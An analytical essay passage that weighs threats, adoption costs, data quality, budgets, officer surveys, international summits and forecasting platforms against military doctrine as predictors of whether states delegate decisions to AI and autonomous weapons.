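In most of the cases so far, other signs pointed to the outcome at least as well as doctrine did. These included the reliability of Soviet computers, Maven's contracts and the jamming over Ukraine, but such signs are easy to pick out once the results are known. A fairer comparison uses general indicators that analysts proposed without a particular outcome in mind. Doctrine is worth reading only if it adds information that these indicators lack. Another indicator is better than doctrine if it appears earlier, distinguishes more clearly between states that delegate and states that don't, or is harder for a government to fake.

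### Threats, champions and careers

*Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), a RAND study for US Army intelligence, proposes seven signs that a foreign military is likely to innovate successfully. A serious external threat, an ambition to change the existing order and having fewer resources than rivals give a state reasons to innovate. A cohesive society makes it easier for the army to get the money and people it needs. Senior officers who champion a new way of fighting, and career paths that let reformers rise, help the army put those resources to use. Recent failure may also help.

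They drew the list from the Israeli forces of 1948–1982, the North Vietnamese army of 1965–1970, and Paraguay in the Chaco War against Bolivia in 1932–1935. All three innovated successfully, so the cases can't show how often the same signs appear in countries where no successful innovation follows. The researchers acknowledged this and asked for studies of failures. They also marked the role of past failure "unclear" in all three cases. Israel's army improved after poor performance in the early 1950s and again after 1973, but it also improved after its victory in 1956.

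The Soviet Union in 1983 is a rough test of the list against a case that failed. The country faced a serious threat from NATO, was short of good electronics, and had a very senior champion of new ideas in Marshal Ogarkov. An analyst using the list would have been fairly optimistic about the reconnaissance-strike complex, but it barely reached the troops.

The RAND team acknowledged the main gap in their approach. Analysts can't estimate whether a state will manage an innovation without knowing what the innovation requires, and to know that they have to understand the state's strategy. The team suggested six places to look for evidence of that strategy, including equipment, training exercises and doctrinal writings, so their alternative to reading doctrine still partly depends on it.

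Threats usually precede doctrine, often by decades, and a hostile neighbour is hard to fake. But an analyst can't use a decades-long threat to predict which year a weapon will arrive, or whether a state will respond with software, fibre-optic cable or more soldiers.

### What an innovation costs and what it disrupts

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, set out adoption-capacity theory. He argued that the spread of an innovation depends on its financial cost and on how much an organisation has to change to use it. The cost is lower when the technology also has civilian uses. An organisation changes more easily if it defines its purpose broadly, spends on experiments and is young enough not to have set habits.

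The theory makes different predictions for different innovations. Aircraft carriers are very expensive and very hard to operate, so few navies took them up. Suicide bombing is cheap but changes how an armed group works, and Horowitz found that older groups with established methods were slower to adopt it than new ones. Applied to the cases in the earlier sections, it gives roughly this:

| Software | Cost | Change it demands | Expected spread | What happened |
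|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal autonomy in small drones | About $50 a drone for one Ukrainian module | Small: a pilot still flies and picks the target | Fast | Russia and Ukraine both used it on a large scale by 2025 |
| Software that proposes targets | High, because it needs surveillance data on a huge scale | Moderate: staff check targets instead of searching for them | Among states with rich intelligence | Israel by 2021, the United States on a large scale in 2026 |
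| Automated command | High | Very large: staffs, reports and authority all have to change | Slow | Soviet officers proposed it in 1963, and no large army has it working throughout |

The theory fits well, but partly because "moderate" and "very large" are judgments that someone who knows the outcome can easily adjust. Its separation of attack from command within one country is more impressive. Doctrine often suggested the opposite order, with Soviet, Russian and American texts promising automated command long before they said much about drones that finish an attack alone.

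Statistical work on drones gives the theory some support. In *Droning On* (2017), Matthew Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that territorial disputes and terrorism made a country more likely to seek drones, and that technological capacity strongly predicted which countries got the most advanced ones. *Who's Prone to Drone?*, a follow-up with Joshua Schwartz covering armed drones from 1994 to 2019, found that non-democracies became more likely than democracies to pursue them after China began exporting them in 2011.

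Supply mostly explains that finding, so it gives little support to Robert Work's idea that authoritarian states prefer machines. China had not joined the export-control agreement that restrained American sales, so governments that Washington would not supply could buy from Beijing. The drones also had human pilots, so buying them involved almost no delegation.

Cost and organisational burden are visible early, sometimes before any army has written about the technology, and no government can fake the price of a component on the open market. They are probably the best alternative to doctrine on timing and for distinguishing kinds of decision. However, they predict who can adopt a technology more reliably than who wants to. The US Air Force could have bought a weapon that searched for its own targets, but declined.

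### Clear data and agreed judgment

The political scientist Jon Lindsay explains why automation works in some military tasks and fails in others. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Lindsay treat AI as a cheap way of making predictions, which is only one part of a decision. Someone also has to supply data and decide what matters, for example how many civilian deaths a target is worth. Combining the two gives four situations:

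| | People agree on what matters | People disagree, or the aims are unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Automation can work | Machines predict and people judge |
| **Poor data** | Armies are tempted to automate too early | People should decide |

Lindsay developed the institutional side of this in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Commercial AI does well because businesses have stable institutions, with standard records, enforceable contracts and customers who mostly want the transaction to succeed. In war, the enemy tries to corrupt the data and disrupt the plan. Armies can create orderly conditions in their own supply depots and headquarters, and he expects AI to be most useful there.

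Missile defence fits the top left of the table, because a ship's radar gives clear data about a fast object heading for the hull and everyone aboard agrees how to respond. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 fit the bottom left, since the rule was clear but the identification was wrong. Command of a whole campaign belongs on the right-hand side, where Chinese officers would also have to deal with falsified training reports.

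Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory concerns where automation works, but a forecaster wants to know where states will try it. Russia's V2U drone probably chooses its own targets with freely available recognition software, in a country full of civilians. Russia appears to have fielded it despite poor data. Goldfarb and Lindsay call this premature automation, but an army under enough pressure may continue it for a long time.

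A state can stage a convincing demonstration, but it will struggle to fake good data for long. Such data is hard for outsiders to get, however. American intelligence overestimated Soviet data links in 1984 despite having satellites and intercepted signals, and a reader of public sources will usually know less. Where the evidence is available, it can reveal a problem decades before doctrine does, as when Soviet colonels described the bad radio links in 1968.

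### Budgets and purchases

Budgets should be more reliable evidence of a government's priorities than manuals, because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a Harvard study group, cites an estimate that military spending on AI worldwide doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The forecast implies growth of about 33 percent a year from 2023 to 2028.

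Such totals depend heavily on what the analyst counts. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027, more than the estimate for all the world's militaries a year later. Presumably the request covers uncrewed weapons as a whole, while the estimate covers only AI. Neither figure measures how many decisions militaries will delegate to machines.

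Actual spending can also differ from a budget request. On 23 November, Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that Congress still had to settle the amounts for the American fiscal year that began on 1 October. Senator Chris Coons thought the final defence total would probably be closer to $1 trillion, and said Congress had run out of time for reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget measures by simple majority.

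*Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the Senate bill, shows nearly $69 billion moving from one-time money into the regular annual budget. Regular money is the better sign of a lasting commitment, because an office that expects it every year can hire people and sign long contracts. The bill also includes $35.6 billion for air and missile defence, where American machines have had the most authority for decades. Of this, $32 billion would buy interceptors, and $170 million, less than half a percent of the total, would go to extra work on the software that determines who or what decides to fire.

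The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticised the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in American training and doctrine. It also recommended about $92 billion above the administration's discretionary request for a group of areas that includes drones, munitions, shipbuilding and readiness. If Congress agrees, the military will order many of the drones before it has updated its doctrine to reflect those lessons.

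Arms purchases can mislead even when the analyst knows exactly what a country bought. Before the Chaco War, Bolivia had almost three times Paraguay's population, along with tanks, aircraft and more artillery. Paraguay was buying trench mortars. The Bolivians knew this and protested, but they assumed that mortars were all a poor country could afford. Paraguay meant to fight a mobile war with small groups of infantry, some with mortars on trucks. Isaacson and colleagues argue that other evidence could have corrected the mistake. Paraguay had not fortified the river that Bolivia expected it to defend, and its officers had studied irregular warfare in French and Soviet schools. The doctrine those officers had learned would have helped explain the purchases.

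Spending on AI may also become a weaker indicator of delegation. Small states used to need their own data, computers and specialists, but Mishra and colleagues point out that they can now license general-purpose models from private companies, several of which once banned military use. A small army could reach level 2 for command, where software recommends plans to officers, with a subscription too small to stand out in its budget.

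Even so, contracts came before doctrine in several of the cases, including Assault Breaker and Maven. Individual purchase notices, such as those China published in 2023 and 2024, are much more useful than spending totals because some of them describe the task the software is meant to do. The notices are hard to fake, but governments can easily classify them, and would most want to hide those for weapons that act alone.

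### What officers think of the machines

Officers can refuse to use software that their government has bought, or use it more than the rules allow, so their trust in it might predict delegation. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, asked officers at the American war colleges how far they trusted and supported systems he described. The systems served either tactical or strategic decisions, and either a person or a machine supervised them. Human supervision mattered to the officers, and their support for a system did not always match their trust in it. This limits how well trust can predict delegation, because an officer may well use a system he distrusts if he thinks the enemy has one.

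Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied reliance more directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, but if soldiers behave similarly, the risk of an army drifting from approving targets to accepting whatever the software proposes would be highest soon after the software was introduced, when most staff had taken only a short course.

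Surveys can reveal officers' views before those views reach doctrine, since today's majors will write the manuals of the 2030s. Anonymous answers are also harder for a ministry to script than a speech. But outsiders can't expect candid answers to the same questions from Chinese or Russian officers, so surveys can't yet compare the states that forecasters most want to compare. Surveys are also better evidence of how carefully people will check a machine than of whether a state will buy it.

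### Summits and treaty talks

Governments also state positions on military AI at international summits. The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its final document, REAIM (2026), begins with the benefits of military AI, such as protecting soldiers and civilians. The 20 legally non-binding principles that follow include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day. Three weeks later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reported 40 signatories.

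The United States and China were not among them. Both endorsed the first summit's document in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the second in 2024. Dawn's report suggests that China also stayed out in 2023, but it describes the two earlier summits together, while RSIS separates them.

These changes of position predict very little. The United States signed in 2023 and 2024 and refused in 2026, but the same directive on autonomous weapons stayed in force and Maven kept growing throughout. China endorsed the 2023 document the same year its armed forces were asking companies for targeting and planning software.

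Signatures are no better at showing which states delegate more decisions to AI. The list of signatories to the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later grew to 45 countries. It includes Ukraine, which uses terminal autonomy on a large scale and may have tried drones that act alone. It also includes Turkey, where a company makes the Kargu-2. A United Nations report of the first use of a lethal autonomous drone, in Libya, concerned the Kargu-2, although it is unclear whether the drone was acting autonomously at the time. Russia and Israel are not on the list, so the heavy users of these weapons include both signatories and non-signatories.

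The United States supported a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's objection to an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. A government can object to global governance while keeping strict rules of its own. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on a separate 2025 resolution about AI and nuclear risk. Yet two of them, the United States and China, had already agreed to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

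On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a week-long conference in Geneva with a decision on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) adds that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

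Opposing a ban in Geneva is probably better evidence of a state's intentions than supporting one. The convention works by consensus among 128 states, so a government can call for a ban knowing that another will block it. Support also shrinks as the commitment grows. Stop Killer Robots counts 163 states that support a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), but only 98 that support a binding treaty or are open to negotiating one. A government that openly opposes a ban draws criticism from the Red Cross, the pope and most of the world, and it would have little reason to accept that if it never expected to want the weapons.

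Even that evidence comes late, because the three governments that Reuters names already had strong arms industries and years of work on military AI when they objected. The drafting could reveal more than the final vote. If a country's negotiators insist on exempting loitering munitions, or on allowing a weapon to continue after it loses its radio link, they show which kind of delegation to machines the country wants to keep. Russia's 2024 definition gave a hint of this sort by leaving out "ordnance", about a year before the drones without radios.

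### Forecasting platforms

On a forecasting platform, people give probabilities for events, and the site scores their forecasts once the outcome is known. Metaculus, one of the largest, has hosted questions about autonomous weapons for years.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the top 10 AI companies will pledge not to develop lethal autonomous weapons? | About 6 (2018) | 2 |
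| Will an autonomous weapon assassinate someone by 2025? | 38% (December 2024) | No |
| When will a G-20 country field fully autonomous lethal weapons? | Median of May 2031 (November 2025) | Open |
| Will the United States sign a treaty banning such weapons before 2031? | 5% (October 2025) | Open |
| Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035? | 68% (December 2024), 80% (October 2025), 75% (2026) | Open |

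*Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge* (Anthony, 2018) ran for only about four months, yet its 96 forecasters overestimated the number of companies that would pledge threefold. This is a small reason for caution when predicting behavior from apparent intentions.

The 124 people who forecast Metaculus' *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?* disagreed widely, with the middle half of their forecasts running from 25 to 64 percent. Founders Pledge reports that the question resolved "no" in January 2025. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the result, so a lower score is better. The crowd's forecast of 38 percent scores 0.14, somewhat better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent, but a single question can't show skill.

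The question about G-20 countries comes closest to the subject, but the answer depends heavily on the wording. On Metaculus (2025), 17 forecasters put a quarter of the probability before late April 2029 and another quarter after July 2037. Yet Russia, a G-20 member, was already using V2U drones with no link to an operator. Forecasters may not have heard of these drones, may have doubted that they chose their targets, or may have thought that a few such drones don't amount to fielding. If the question had counted automatic missile defence, it would have been settled before it opened.

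Wombat's *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict* asks about small drones that hunt people. It excludes military conflicts, so the high probability mostly reflects fear of terrorists and criminals and is a poor guide to what states will do. The probability rose from 68 to 80 percent and then fell to 75, but these changes are too small to read much into, and there were only 53 forecasters at the first of those dates.

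Crowd forecasts don't appear to signal changes earlier than doctrine does, because forecasters read the same manuals, budgets and news as everyone else. For the same reason, they may add little for an analyst who has already read the manuals. The advantage of forecasters is that they give probabilities and dates that are later checked against outcomes, whereas general staffs rarely, if ever, attach probabilities to their predictions.

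Secrecy also limits forecasting questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* concerns lethal force against a human target, and it can resolve "yes" only if someone with authority to speak acknowledges the use. The United States could use such a drone many times without acknowledging it, and the result would not change. A question about physical evidence, such as whether investigators will recover a weapon that has target-recognition code and no means of contacting an operator, would depend much less on what governments choose to admit.
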